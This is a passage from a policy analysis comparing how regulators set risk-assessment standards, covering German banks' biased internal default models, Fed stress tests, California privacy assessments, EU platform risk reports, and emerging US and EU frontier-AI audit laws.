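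DFS learned that the certificate was false because its examiners went through the company's records. The certificate made the case easier to prove, since the company had signed a claim that the records contradicted. The examiners only had to recognise that a document was missing, which is much easier than judging the quality of a risk assessment. DFS brought the case itself, whereas DIGIT would have to rely on the Attorney General to sue a developer over a false report on catastrophic risk.

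### How banks estimate the risk of their own loans

A bank's capital is the money from shareholders that absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. Under the first international agreement on bank capital, Basel I, a bank needed €8 of capital for an unsecured loan of €100 to a company, however healthy the company was. This encouraged banks to lend to riskier borrowers, whose loans earned more interest but required no more capital.

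Basel II, which Germany adopted in 2007, let banks apply to use their own models to estimate the probability that a borrower will default within a year. Regulators supply the formula that converts this probability into a risk weight, and the bank must hold capital worth 8 percent of the weighted loan. A borrower with a 0.38 percent chance of default has a weight of about 65 percent, so a €100 loan requires €5.19 of capital. If the true chance is 0.54 percent, the loan should require €6.09. By reporting a probability about 30 percent too low, the bank would hold 90 cents less capital than it should for every €100 it lends to such borrowers.

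Supervisors had to approve each model, and the bank had to show that it had used the model internally for at least three years. This was therefore quite close to the enforced self-regulation that Braithwaite proposed. The government also wrote the scale and the formula, much as the FAA had for aircraft.

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, tested whether banks reported these probabilities accurately. Of the 1,603 German banks in their data, 45 of the largest adopted the new approach, moving their loans over one portfolio at a time as supervisors approved the models. For several years, the same bank therefore reported some probabilities that determined its capital and others that didn't yet.

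| Loans by the 45 banks, 2008–2012 | Estimate sets the capital | Estimate doesn't yet set the capital |
|---|---|---|
| Average reported probability of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Loans that defaulted within a year | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

The banks were slightly too cautious on loans where the estimate had no effect on their capital, and much too optimistic on loans where it did. The two groups of loans might have differed in other ways, so Behn and colleagues also looked at companies that borrowed from two of these banks at once, where only one bank's estimate counted towards its capital. Both banks estimated the chance that the company would default within a year, and the bank whose capital depended on its estimate reported a probability 22 to 29 percent lower.

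Behn and colleagues estimate that the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion in capital, 76 percent more, if they had used actual default rates for the unsecured part of these loans. Most of the shortfall came from the loans that looked safest. Among the 25 percent of loans with the lowest reported risk, banks put the average chance of default at 0.06 percent, but 0.53 percent defaulted.

It's harder to tell whether the banks did this deliberately. Banks with less capital reported lower probabilities of default for the same borrower in the same year, which fits a deliberate effort to save capital. The interest rates fit this too, because a bank that thought a borrower was safe would normally charge less. Behn and colleagues had to infer the rates from other data for a small part of the sample. But a bank may also win a customer because its model is too optimistic about them. If five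 banks estimate a company's risk with honest errors, the one with the lowest estimate can offer the best terms, and its estimate ends up in the data. Behn and colleagues can't rule this out as part of the explanation, and they don't accuse the banks of fraud.

The approved models were slightly better than the others at telling risky borrowers from safe ones, but they underestimated the general level of risk. Similarly, an AI developer's tests might correctly show that its new model is more dangerous than the last one, while the company's report understates how dangerous both are.

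### Why the supervisors missed it

Many of the banks had more than 100 models each, and officials reviewed them one at a time. A supervisor reviewing 200 of the apparently safest loans would have expected about 0.1 defaults in a year and typically seen one, which is easy to attribute to bad luck. Behn and colleagues had nearly 60,000 observations of such loans. The reported probabilities implied about 36 defaults, but roughly 315 occurred.

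The banks also didn't lower the estimates on existing loans when a portfolio moved to the new approach. Officials would have noticed such a change. The problem was worst in new loans. Under the new approach, the gap between actual and reported defaults was about 0.8 to 1 percentage point larger for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before it.

Officials who review AI developers' frameworks one by one could miss a shared bias in the same way. The researchers found the banks' bias because Germany's central bank collected the same figures from every bank in the same format and matched each estimate to what later happened. That is another argument for a common reporting standard. The interest rates also show the value of comparing what a company tells its regulator with how it behaves elsewhere. If a developer reported that a model couldn't work reliably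 without supervision, but had let it run the company's servers unattended for a month, an official should probably ask the developer to explain the discrepancy.

An American study, Plosser and Santos's *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (2014), supports the main finding with a different method. It used loans that several banks had made jointly to compare the banks' risk estimates for the same loan. The data cover 15 banks and 14,870 loans between 2010 and 2013. Banks with less capital reported lower risk, with differences of up to one percentage point in the probability of default. For a typical loan, a difference that large could change the capital a bank had to hold by about a third.

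Plosser and Santos compared each bank's estimate with the median for the same loan, not with actual defaults, so they can show that banks' estimates differed in a direction that suited them but not which bank was right. Some of the 15 banks were still in a trial period, when their estimates didn't yet set their capital requirements. Behn and colleagues found the bias mainly in the safest loans, while Plosser and Santos found that a bank's capital mattered more for its estimates on risky ones. Both explain their result by the shape of the same regulatory formula. Because that explanation has been used for opposite patterns, it deserves less confidence than the finding that banks short of capital tend to report less risk.

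Regulators have since limited how much a bank can gain from using its own model. Under the latest Basel agreement, which countries are still phasing in, a bank's own models can't reduce its capital requirement below 72.5 percent of what the standard method would give. If the standard method requires €8 and the bank's model suggests €4, the bank will need €5.80. A later review, *Model-Based Capital Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2025), favours simpler measures such as a leverage ratio, which compares capital with total assets, mostly regardless of how risky they are. A leverage ratio is crude, but a bank can't reduce the capital it requires by being optimistic about borrowers.

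Behn and colleagues expect that having supervisors write the models would reduce the bias, but they doubt that it would solve the problem. Once banks know the model, they can look for borrowers that it rates as safer than they are.

### Tests that the supervisor writes

Since 2009 the US Federal Reserve has run stress tests on large banks, using an imaginary recession that its own staff design. In the 2025 scenario, unemployment rose to 10 percent and house prices fell by a third. The 22 banks supplied data on their loans and investments, and the Fed used its own models to estimate that they would together lose about $550 billion and still have enough capital. Each bank's result helps determine how much capital it must hold. Because the Fed applies the same recession and models to every bank, differences in results mostly reflect differences between the banks.

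The usual objection is that companies will prepare for the test they know is coming and neglect everything else. For years the Fed kept the details of its models secret because it feared that banks would change their business to get better results without becoming safer, and that they would all copy its models and share its mistakes. Banks complained that they couldn't challenge a secret calculation that determined their capital requirements. Their trade associations sued in December 2024, and in October 2025 the Fed proposed to publish the models for comment.

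Cato Institute's *More Proof Math Gone Mad* presents the German study as independent support for Kevin Dowd's criticism of the Fed's models. The study tested models written by banks, so it isn't direct evidence about the Fed's. Silicon Valley Bank is a better example. It failed in March 2023, after rising interest rates had cut the value of its bonds. The main scenarios in the Fed's stress tests for 2022 and 2023 had short-term interest rates close to zero. The bank wasn't yet subject to the test, but passing it would have revealed little about the risk from rising rates.

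The Fed has usually published each year's scenario in February but applied it to the loans and investments that banks held at the end of December, so a bank couldn't rearrange them after seeing the scenario. An AI regulator could copy this protection by writing new questions each year and putting them to a version of the model that the developer had already finished training.

Even if a new statute let DIGIT order such a test, it would face the same conflict as the Fed. It would have to open the rule to public comment, but published questions could end up in a model's training data. DIGIT might publish the procedure and the scoring but keep the questions secret. Developers would then have to trust that the questions were fair or rely on an independent expert to check them.

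### What a regulator can count

Banks' models are easier to check than AI risk assessments because borrowers default often. In the German data, banks predicted about 4,200 defaults among the loans whose estimates set the banks' capital, but about 6,200 occurred. Supervisors still took years to recognise the problem. Bankers and regulators have always found loans that almost never default the hardest to judge, and these loans most resemble a catastrophic risk.

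Suppose eight AI developers each report a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, when the true figure is 1 in 100. After ten years without a catastrophe, officials would have 80 company-years of data. The chance of seeing no catastrophe in that time would be about 92 percent if the reports were right, and about 45 percent at the true risk. Officials would therefore have learned very little about whether the developers had understated the risk.

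A bank supervisor can also penalise a bank that reported low risks and then lost far more than it predicted. For an AI catastrophe, a similar penalty would come after people had died, and the developer might not have enough money left to pay it. A regulator could check developers' forecasts of more common events, such as how often users get past a model's filters. But a developer might predict those accurately and still be badly wrong about the chance that one of those users builds a weapon.

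## Privacy and online platforms

Invasions of privacy and effects on elections are also much harder to count than loan defaults. California and the European Union both make digital companies assess such risks. California's privacy agency lists what each assessment must contain, while the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) names the risks that the largest platforms must consider and lets each platform choose its own method.

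### How California's privacy agency wrote the contents

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) gives residents rights over the data that businesses hold about them. Voters strengthened it in 2020, and the amended act required a new regulator, the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA), to issue regulations mandating risk assessments. An early draft, CPPA's *Draft Risk Assessment Regulations* (2023), reproduced this instruction above the proposed rules. The instruction is firmer than the provision in the RAISE Act, which only lets DIGIT adopt rules "as needed".

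The CCPA also sets the purpose of the assessments, which is to have a business restrict or stop a use of personal data if the risk to people's privacy outweighs the benefits to them, the business and the public. The agency lists what the assessments contain, and the business weighs the risks against the benefits.

CPPA first asked for comments in February 2023, according to its *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology (ADMT)*. It formally proposed the rules in November 2024 and adopted them in July 2025, and they took effect on January 1, 2026. The process took almost three years, including 13 months from the formal proposal. DIGIT could in theory finish a template in about four months, but California's experience suggests this is optimistic. However, DIGIT would regulate a handful of companies, while CPPA (2024) expected its rules to cover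 about 52,000.

Every business under the CCPA must make an assessment before it starts any of six activities, as Morgan Lewis' *CCPA Risk Assessment Requirements and Best Practices* (2026) explains. The final text, CPPA (2026), lists them:

- selling personal data or sharing it for advertising;
- processing sensitive data, apart from routine uses such as payroll;
- letting software make a significant decision about someone, such as whether to hire them, without human involvement;
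- inferring things like health or reliability from systematic observation of workers, job applicants or students;
- inferring such things from someone's presence in a sensitive location, such as a clinic;
- using personal data to train software for significant decisions, or for recognising faces or emotions.

These triggers leave a business much less discretion than the words "foreseeable and material" leave an AI developer. A company either sells personal data or doesn't, and one that does must do the assessment even if it expects to find little risk.

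The business must then write a report stating why it wants the data, what kinds it will use, roughly how many people the data describe, how long it will keep the data, who else will receive them, and what safeguards it plans. The agency tried to prevent empty answers by giving examples of them. A business may not give its purpose as "to improve our services", but it may say that it wants to answer customers' privacy requests faster. DIGIT could give similar examples for developers' use of "as appropriate".

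The report must also name the people who supplied the information and those who approved it. At least one approver must have a say in whether the activity goes ahead, so a business can't leave the whole job to a compliance officer with no influence over that decision. The business must review each assessment every three years and update it within 45 days of a material change, which the agency defines as one that creates a new harm, makes a known harm larger or more likely, or weakens a safeguard. That definition would transfer quite easily to AI models because it depends on how a change affects risk, not on the type of change.

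### What the agency removed

The CPPA weakened its rules considerably after formally proposing them. CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce, pointed out that the 2020 ballot initiative required attention to "the impact on business and innovation". Governor Newsom also gave feedback, according to Foley & Lardner's *California Privacy Protection Agency Approves Draft Regulations*. The agency explained each cut in its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*, usually by saying that the cut would "simplify implementation for businesses at this time".

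| Subject | Proposed rule | Final rule |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly filing | A short version of each assessment | The number of assessments for each activity, and the types of data involved |
| Executive's statement | Has reviewed, understood and approved every assessment | The business made the assessments, and the filing is true |
| Benefits and harms | The business documents them | The business must identify them, but needn't put them in the report |
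| Safeguards | Explain how they address each harm | List them |
| Update after a material change | Immediately | As soon as feasible, within 45 days |
| Profiling for behavioral advertising | Triggers an assessment | No longer a trigger in itself |

The strangest change concerns benefits and harms. A business must still decide whether the harms outweigh the benefits, but the report it keeps for officials doesn't have to mention either. The agency or the Attorney General can demand the report, and the business must hand it over within 30 days. They would learn what data the business uses and how it protects that data, but perhaps not what the business thought could go wrong. Many businesses will presumably write down the harms and benefits anyway, since it is hard to weigh them otherwise.

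The yearly filing contains even less. According to an agency fact sheet, the short version that CPPA originally planned to collect would have described the activity, the reason for it, the data and the protections. Now an executive declares under penalty of perjury that the business conducted its assessments and that the information in the filing is true. An executive could honestly sign this even if the business did the assessments badly. The agency says the counts of assessments are enough to check whether businesses are following the rules and to write the public summary that the law requires. That summary could include how many assessments businesses conducted, but not what they found.

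The agency had a practical reason to collect less. If 50,000 businesses had each filed one short assessment, reading them all at ten minutes each would have taken more than 8,000 hours, or over four years of one person's work. But California Department of Finance (2024) put the continuing cost to state government of the whole package, including rules on cybersecurity and automated decisions, at about $66,000 a year. That would hardly pay for one specialist, so thousands of the assessments would probably have gone unread.

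DIGIT is in a much better position, with $10.4 million and perhaps eight companies to supervise. Its staff could read every quarterly summary several times, so it has little reason to copy California's filing, though it could copy the contents of the underlying report.

### What the cuts saved

The agency originally estimated that its package would cost businesses $9.725 billion over ten years. After the changes, the estimate fell to $4.835 billion. However, the agency's own figures suggest that detailed risk assessments were not expensive and that trimming them did not save billions.

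Risk assessments account for $621 million of the final total, or 13 percent. The agency estimated that its changes reduced the number of businesses that must do assessments by 2 percent and the hours each assessment takes by 10 percent. If cost is proportional to both, the assessments would have cost about $704 million before the changes (621 / (0.98 × 0.90)). The cuts to risk assessments would then have saved about $83 million, less than 2 percent of the total reduction.

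Most of the savings came from the rules on cybersecurity audits and automated decisions. Part of the savings came only from a change in accounting. The agency decided that businesses should already be using a recognised security framework under existing law, so it stopped counting some of the hours as a cost of the new rules.

The remaining risk-assessment costs average about $1,200 a year for each business in the agency's original count. Costs differ widely between businesses, and the agency based its estimates of hours on its own "knowledge and expertise", so they could be quite wrong. Assessing a frontier model would also cost far more. Still, the estimates suggest that the agency gave up a written record of harms, and a yearly filing with some content, for a fairly small saving.

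The estimated benefits are less reliable. They rose from $186 billion to $282 billion over ten years, even though the agency reduced the requirements and delayed the audits. The agency attributes the growth to cumulative reductions in cybercrime once the rules are fully in force. Such a figure is a poor justification for any particular question on a form.

The same regulation treats cybersecurity audits more strictly than privacy assessments. Auditors may be employees if they are independent, as in New York's cybersecurity regulation, but their findings can't rest mainly on what managers tell them. An executive must declare, under penalty of perjury, that the business did not try to influence the auditor. The agency expects these audits to cost $3.4 billion over ten years, more than five times as much as the risk assessments. The audits cover a business's whole security program, so the figures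 aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that independent checking can cost much more than filling in a detailed form.

### Platforms that choose their own method

The DSA requires very large online platforms and search engines to assess "systemic" risks, including the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections and public debate. They must consider how their systems for recommending posts and selecting advertisements contribute to these risks. They must also take measures to reduce the risks, undergo independent audits, and publish reports on their assessments. The DSA doesn't provide a scoring scale or template for the assessments.

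The first batch of reports appeared in late November 2024, and *DSA risk assessment reports* (Albert, 2024) noted immediate questions about their timing, redactions and formats. The platforms had also divided up the risks differently. *Reading the Systemic Risk Assessments for Major Speech Platforms* (Bernard, 2024) describes how Meta sorted the DSA's list into seven risks and added an eighth category for deceptive and misleading content. A reader comparing Meta with a competitor would first have to work out which categories matched.

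The most detailed review is ECNL's *Five Critical Lessons from Three Years of DSA Risk Assessments* (2026). ECNL, a civil-society organisation based in The Hague, read the assessments of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube from 2023 to 2025, focusing on fundamental rights. Each assessment was over 100 pages long. The later ones were better organised and easier to read, but ECNL saw no meaningful improvement in their content.

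In the first round, most of the reports had no section on fundamental rights. By the third, every platform's report except YouTube's had one. But TikTok rated the remaining risk to all these rights together as "medium", without showing how severe or likely it considered the harm to each. X sorted its risks into three tiers and didn't disclose the criteria for any of them. TikTok's "medium" rating and X's second tier, which is also for medium risks, could therefore mean quite different things.

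Facebook and Instagram listed the ways moderation can go wrong, such as removing posts that break no rules, but did not say how often it had gone wrong that year. The passages that ECNL quotes from the two reports are identical except for the platform's name. Both platforms belong to Meta and probably share many of these problems, but readers can't tell from identical text where the platforms differ.

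ECNL judged the reports partly against its own recommendations, so it was likely to find fault with them, but other reviewers have reached similar conclusions. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025) found that the first reports were vague about data and methods and included too little about how a platform's design creates risk. It called for consistent and reliable metrics. The research institute CERRE found a few useful details when it looked for evidence on terrorist content, but its *Evaluating systemic risk management under the DSA* criticizes a "lack of detail and comparability".

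CERRE also thinks a better format would have limited benefit, because these are compliance documents in which a company tries to show that it is doing its best. Auditors don't entirely solve this problem, since they check whether the company has the right processes and policies. A platform could pass such an audit even if its well-run process misjudged the risk.

Criticism of the first reports also did little to improve the second set, at least on elections and public debate. Two civil-society groups, Liberties and the European Partnership for Democracy, compared the two sets on points such as whether readers could measure the effect of a platform's safeguards. Arning, writing for Liberties, reports that they found "no meaningful evolution". A year is a short time for a large company to change how it assesses risk, but the platforms could have added a table of figures in that time.

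### Figures that nobody defined

Some of the best evidence in ECNL's review comes from separate transparency reports, where the DSA requires platforms to publish particular figures. In the first half of 2025, users complained to YouTube about 483,750 moderation decisions, and YouTube reversed 247,357 of them, or 51 percent. TikTok reinstated about 43 percent of the items users complained about, while reporting that its automated moderation was over 98 percent accurate.

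TikTok's two figures, 98 percent accuracy for its removal software and roughly 1.3 million items put back, may both be right. If the software had removed a hypothetical 100 million items with that accuracy, it would have made 2 million mistakes, more than enough to explain the items put back. ECNL doesn't know how many of the disputed items the software had removed, and TikTok didn't discuss the difference between the figures in its risk assessment, so readers can't tell whether this is the explanation.

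X's accuracy figure is less informative. X limits the reach of some posts and labels them. It reported that users appealed about 2 percent of these labels and that 1 percent of the appeals succeeded, which it interpreted as roughly 99 percent accuracy. For 100,000 labelled posts, that would mean about 2,000 appeals and 20 reversals. Nobody reviewed the other 98,000 labels on appeal, and some of those users may not have noticed the label or thought an appeal worthwhile. The figure also excludes every harmful post that X failed to label.

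The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report the accuracy of their automated moderation, but three companies used different measures, so readers can't compare their figures. Instagram reported the share of automated removals that it later reversed. It admitted that some reversals don't correct errors and that some errors are never reversed.

AI developers could also make their models' filters look effective by reporting overall accuracy. If a model receives a million requests and 1,000 of them are dangerous, a filter that blocks nothing is 99.9 percent accurate. A reporting standard should therefore require developers to report how many dangerous requests the filter blocked, how many it missed, and how many harmless requests it blocked by mistake. It should also require them to explain how they found the missed requests, because a developer that doesn't look for them will report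 very few.

A common data format also lets outsiders check a company's reports against each other. *From Reports to Reality* (2025), a study of Instagram, compares the platform's transparency reports, risk assessment and audit with its entries in a public EU database, which cover more than 32 million moderation decisions in May 2025. Researchers couldn't attempt such a comparison if each platform kept its own records in its own format.

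### What European officials have added

The European Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators, published its first report on systemic risks with the European Commission in 2025. Officials had spent a year going through the platforms' assessments to find the most prominent and recurrent risks, according to Scott's *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* (2025). They also used audits, independent research and contributions from civil society. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Digital Services Act report lays out landscape of systemic risks online*, the report describes some of the platforms' safeguards, such as software that detects emojis used as code for illegal drugs.

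The Board will publish such a report every year and plans to say more about good practice as evidence accumulates. This is a gradual way to write a standard, in which companies try different methods, officials read the results, and the better methods may eventually become what everyone expects. Schuett and colleagues recommend a similar approach for testing AI models.

This approach works only if officials distinguish good methods from bad ones. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026), a critique of the Board's first report, argues that the Board needs to examine the platforms' assessments critically and use more outside research. If the Board merely summarises what platforms say, the platforms' own descriptions of risk could become the official ones. The process is also slow. After three rounds of assessments, officials had yet to give the platforms the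 guidance that ECNL wrote its review partly to influence.

DIGIT could publish a similar yearly review of developers' reports without any power to make rules. But with so few developers, it would have trouble describing a method without revealing whose it was. It would also have to leave out confidential details from the quarterly summaries.

### Whether more detail produced better reports

| Layer | California privacy rules | Digital Services Act |
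|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Six activities trigger an assessment; the agency suggests harms to consider | The law lists broad risks; platforms define the categories within them |
| Method | The business weighs harms against benefits, with no common scale | The platform chooses |
| Format | The agency lists what the report must contain | The platform chooses |
| Sign-off and checking | An executive attests that the business made the assessments; officials can demand the reports | Independent auditors check the platform's processes |
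| What the public sees | The agency's summary of the filings | The platform's report, with redactions |

Nobody can yet say whether California's more detailed rules produce more useful assessments. Businesses don't have to file anything until April 1, 2028, more than five years after the agency first asked for comments. Even then, they will file mostly counts and keep the full reports unless officials ask for them. European researchers have been able to criticise the platforms' assessments in detail because the DSA made the platforms publish them, so a lack of similar criticism in California wouldn't show that its reports were better.

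The two laws also cover different problems. A shop that wants to sell its customers' addresses can describe the data, the buyer and the safeguards fairly easily. A platform with many millions of users will find it much harder to estimate its effect on an election. If California's reports turn out to be clearer, the easier subject might explain why.

A comparison within the DSA is more informative because it involves the same companies, law and years. ECNL could calculate how often YouTube reversed its decisions because the transparency report gave the number of complaints and reversals. It couldn't work out why TikTok rated a risk as "medium" because TikTok had decided for itself what to explain. The DSA also required platforms to report a figure for accuracy but let them decide what it meant, so their figures weren't comparable.

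That is reasonable evidence for specifying and defining figures, which DIGIT could do in its template. It is weaker evidence for prescribing how a company should reach its overall judgement, since neither California nor the EU has tried that. An official form could have made TikTok show the severity and likelihood behind its rating, but TikTok would still have decided what they were.

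## Arrangements that divide the writing of AI standards

The European Union gives AI developers more direction than it gives platforms. A statute sets the duty, a code of practice details the work, and each developer writes its own reports and framework. American legislators have mostly relied on private auditors to check what developers do, but the legislative texts differ on what standard auditors should apply.

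### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York. Article 55 requires these developers to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure, but it doesn't explain how.

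Independent experts led the drafting of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. About a thousand people took part, and the European Commission published the code in July 2025. Every company that signs the safety chapter must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for other risks.

Each signatory then writes its own framework, with measurable risk tiers. Under the code, a signatory may not go ahead with a model unless it has found the model's risks acceptable. California and New York don't impose this condition. But the signatory chooses the tiers and decides what is acceptable, so a company with lax criteria can meet the condition easily.

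The code is stricter about the report on each model, which the signatory sends to the Commission's AI Office. The report must explain why the remaining risk is acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. It must include samples of the model's inputs and outputs during testing, so officials see more than a score. The signatory must normally also use outside evaluators, with exceptions for models similar to one it has already shown to be safe and for companies that can't find anyone qualified. Boeing's assessment of the 737 MAX might have drawn more attention if the company had been required to state that its rating held only if pilots reacted within about four seconds.

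Developers still have plenty of discretion, such as the "holistic judgment" in the framework that OpenAI wrote for California and the EU.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to make models they released before August 2025 comply.

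The Commission enforces the act rather than the code, so a company that signs the code may still fail to comply with the act. If Commission officials consider a framework inadequate, they can ask whether the company has assessed and reduced its risks as Article 55 requires. New York's DIGIT can ask only whether a framework covers the listed subjects in enough detail.

A developer may refuse to sign the code, as Meta did in 2025. It must then show the Commission that it meets the act's duties by other adequate means, and the Commission has warned that such companies can expect more requests for information. The Commission also suggested that they compare their own measures with the code, so the code influences even companies that rejected it. Once a standards committee finishes a European standard on the subject, developers that follow it will be presumed to conform.

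The AI Act also allowed the Commission to impose its own common rules if the drafters missed a deadline in August 2025 or the AI Office found the code inadequate. Officials found the code adequate just before the deadline. The threat probably helped, because companies that blocked a useful code would have risked rules written without them. New York's legislature gave developers no similar reason to agree on a common standard.

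### What an auditor checks in Illinois

Illinois' SB 315 largely follows the California and New York laws but adds an annual audit. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor starting January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor must have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models and follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices".

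Such standards cover how an auditor should gather evidence and stay independent, but not whether a model is too dangerous to release. Lawyers describe the auditor's criteria in several ways. The law firm Skadden and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* refer to compliance with the whole act. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* and the law firm Wilson Sonsini mention only the act's framework requirements, while Akerman, another firm, expects auditors to determine whether developers follow "their stated protocols". Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes audits "examining model risks and mitigations", which sounds more like judging safety itself.

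Under most of these readings, the auditor compares the company with a document that the company wrote. An audit of legal compliance has to do this if the law requires a developer to follow its own framework. Crowell & Moring's wording may be shorthand, since the other firms all describe an audit of compliance.

This leaves open who should decide what a good assessment contains. One of the two hypothetical companies described earlier tests for biological risk with a multiple-choice exam and promises only that managers will "consider" the results. It would probably pass the audit. The audit would report a deviation by the other company, which released its model a week before an outside reviewer had finished. A reader who saw only the audit results would trust the less careful company. The more careful company could also get a clean report next year by dropping its promise of an outside review.

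The audit could still settle factual disputes. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI privately assigned the risk tiers that the Midas Project says are missing. An auditor could find out quickly because, according to Wilson Sonsini, the developer must hand over unredacted documents. The auditor would also have to decide what a phrase such as "where appropriate and practicable" requires, so auditors may end up writing a small part of the standard.

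Illinois officials can't easily write the standards that SB 315 leaves out. In *Congress Should Do Something*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock (2026) points out that the act gives no agency explicit power to make rules. If a developer's framework satisfies the act but is too weak, the audit can't force the developer to improve it.

### Verifiers and auditors in California

California took almost the opposite approach, setting conditions for auditors without requiring frontier developers to hire them. Governor Newsom signed two bills on September 9, 2026. The first creates a category of "independent verification organizations" (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). By January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must decide how these organizations can apply for official designation and how they could lose it.

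Each applicant proposes the benchmarks, metrics and methods it would use to judge an AI system. The agency's criteria cover the verifier's expertise, independence and ability to assess risk. The statute doesn't set a safety standard for the model, although an earlier version referred to assessments under an "advanced safety standard", according to an analysis by the California Assembly. The verifier therefore applies its own criteria, but the agency must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Those groups could eventually agree on more uniform criteria.

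A designated verifier that used poor methods could lose its designation. The developer would face no direct consequence, and SB 813 states that nobody has to hire a verifier to develop or deploy a model. A developer might still want an audit, because a court hearing a claim that its model caused harm can consider the audit. The audit wouldn't decide the case, so the developer has some reason to choose a verifier that a judge would respect.

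The second bill, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), regulates people who audit the controls that a company needs to comply with state law. From January 2029, they must register before selling these audits. They must follow "widely recognized industry standards appropriate to the system", but only "to the extent appropriate standards are available".

That exception could be very large for catastrophic risk, because there is little agreement on how to test for it. An auditor with no recognised standard to apply may use the company's framework instead. AB 1405 requires the auditor to report whether the company followed its internal safety protocols, what the audit left out, and where access or evidence was inadequate. An honest audit could therefore still leave an inadequate framework no better than before.

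Other states are considering similar arrangements. Virginia has told officials to study whether independent verifiers would work, according to DLA Piper (2026). New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would use state-licensed examiners.

### The federal bills

In mid-2026, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. The draft would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) a statutory basis and $100 million a year for three years, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. That is nearly ten times what New York budgeted for its own act. CAISI, which now tests models under voluntary agreements, would also license private verifiers that large developers would have to hire (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). The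 verifiers would check legal compliance and judge whether the developer's safeguards were adequate.

Under the draft, the Commerce Department could set the "form, manner, and minimum quality" of frameworks and system cards. Bullock considered this a significant improvement on the state laws, because a company can comply with California's law by publishing a document with very little in it. He gave xAI's framework as an example. But he couldn't tell what would happen if a verifier found a developer's safeguards inadequate, and he opposed the draft as written because it would override too many state laws.

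Trahan and Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23, 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) doesn't mention CAISI and would instead have a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security license the verifiers. The Under Secretary would have to issue minimum requirements for developers' frameworks within 180 days of enactment, and then review them at least once a year. By comparison, California's privacy agency needed about eight months just to get from a formal proposal to adoption.

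The bill would require a developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years to have an annual audit of whether it follows its own framework, much as in Illinois. Minimum requirements would stop the framework from being completely empty. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period would also have to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether the framework was good enough.

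Under the statute, the verifier would judge whether the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and the model's benefits are worth $10 billion. The model passes if the chance of a catastrophe is below 1 percent. If the verifier instead accepts an estimate of $100 billion in benefits, the model passes if the chance is below 10 percent. Congress would write the formula, but the verifier would supply the figures that determine how much danger the public must accept. The test has no upper limit on risk like the one Britain's Health and Safety Executive suggests for workers.

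If the verifier recommended changes, the developer would have 14 days to describe what it had done or planned to do. The verifier would then have a week to give an opinion on whether that was enough. The penalties of up to $1 million a day cover failures such as not hiring a verifier, refusing access or not submitting a response. They don't expressly cover a developer that responds on time but does too little. The Under Secretary must write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action". Those rules might close this gap, but the phrase appears in a list about licensing verifiers and may refer only to verifiers.

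The bill gives officials much more power in an emergency. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days at first, and then for renewable periods of 90 days. Violating the order could bring a penalty of $10 million a day. The bill defines an imminent risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", which could arguably include almost any serious risk that exists now. A court might well read the definition more narrowly, which would leave officials with little power to act when a framework was inadequate but there was not yet an emergency.

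Politico reported in November that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might proceed without Obernolte, who hadn't agreed to the changes (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The new version would expand incident reporting, require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement, and override only state laws that are less strict. Trahan will be in the majority from January because the Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, but H.R. 9925 will lapse when the current Congress ends, and she would have to reintroduce it.

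The executive branch has meanwhile relied on companies' promises. On September 29, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. Because the accord is voluntary, neither CAISI nor anyone else can penalise a company under it for choosing an undemanding auditor. A company that publicly misrepresented its audit might still face a claim for deceptive practices, like the one California has brought against OpenAI.

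Anthropic's proposed law is closer to the FRONTIER Act than to Illinois' audit, because its evaluator would say publicly whether it disagreed with the developer's conclusions about risk. OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules in September 2026, according to Reuters.

### Whether private verifiers would be lenient

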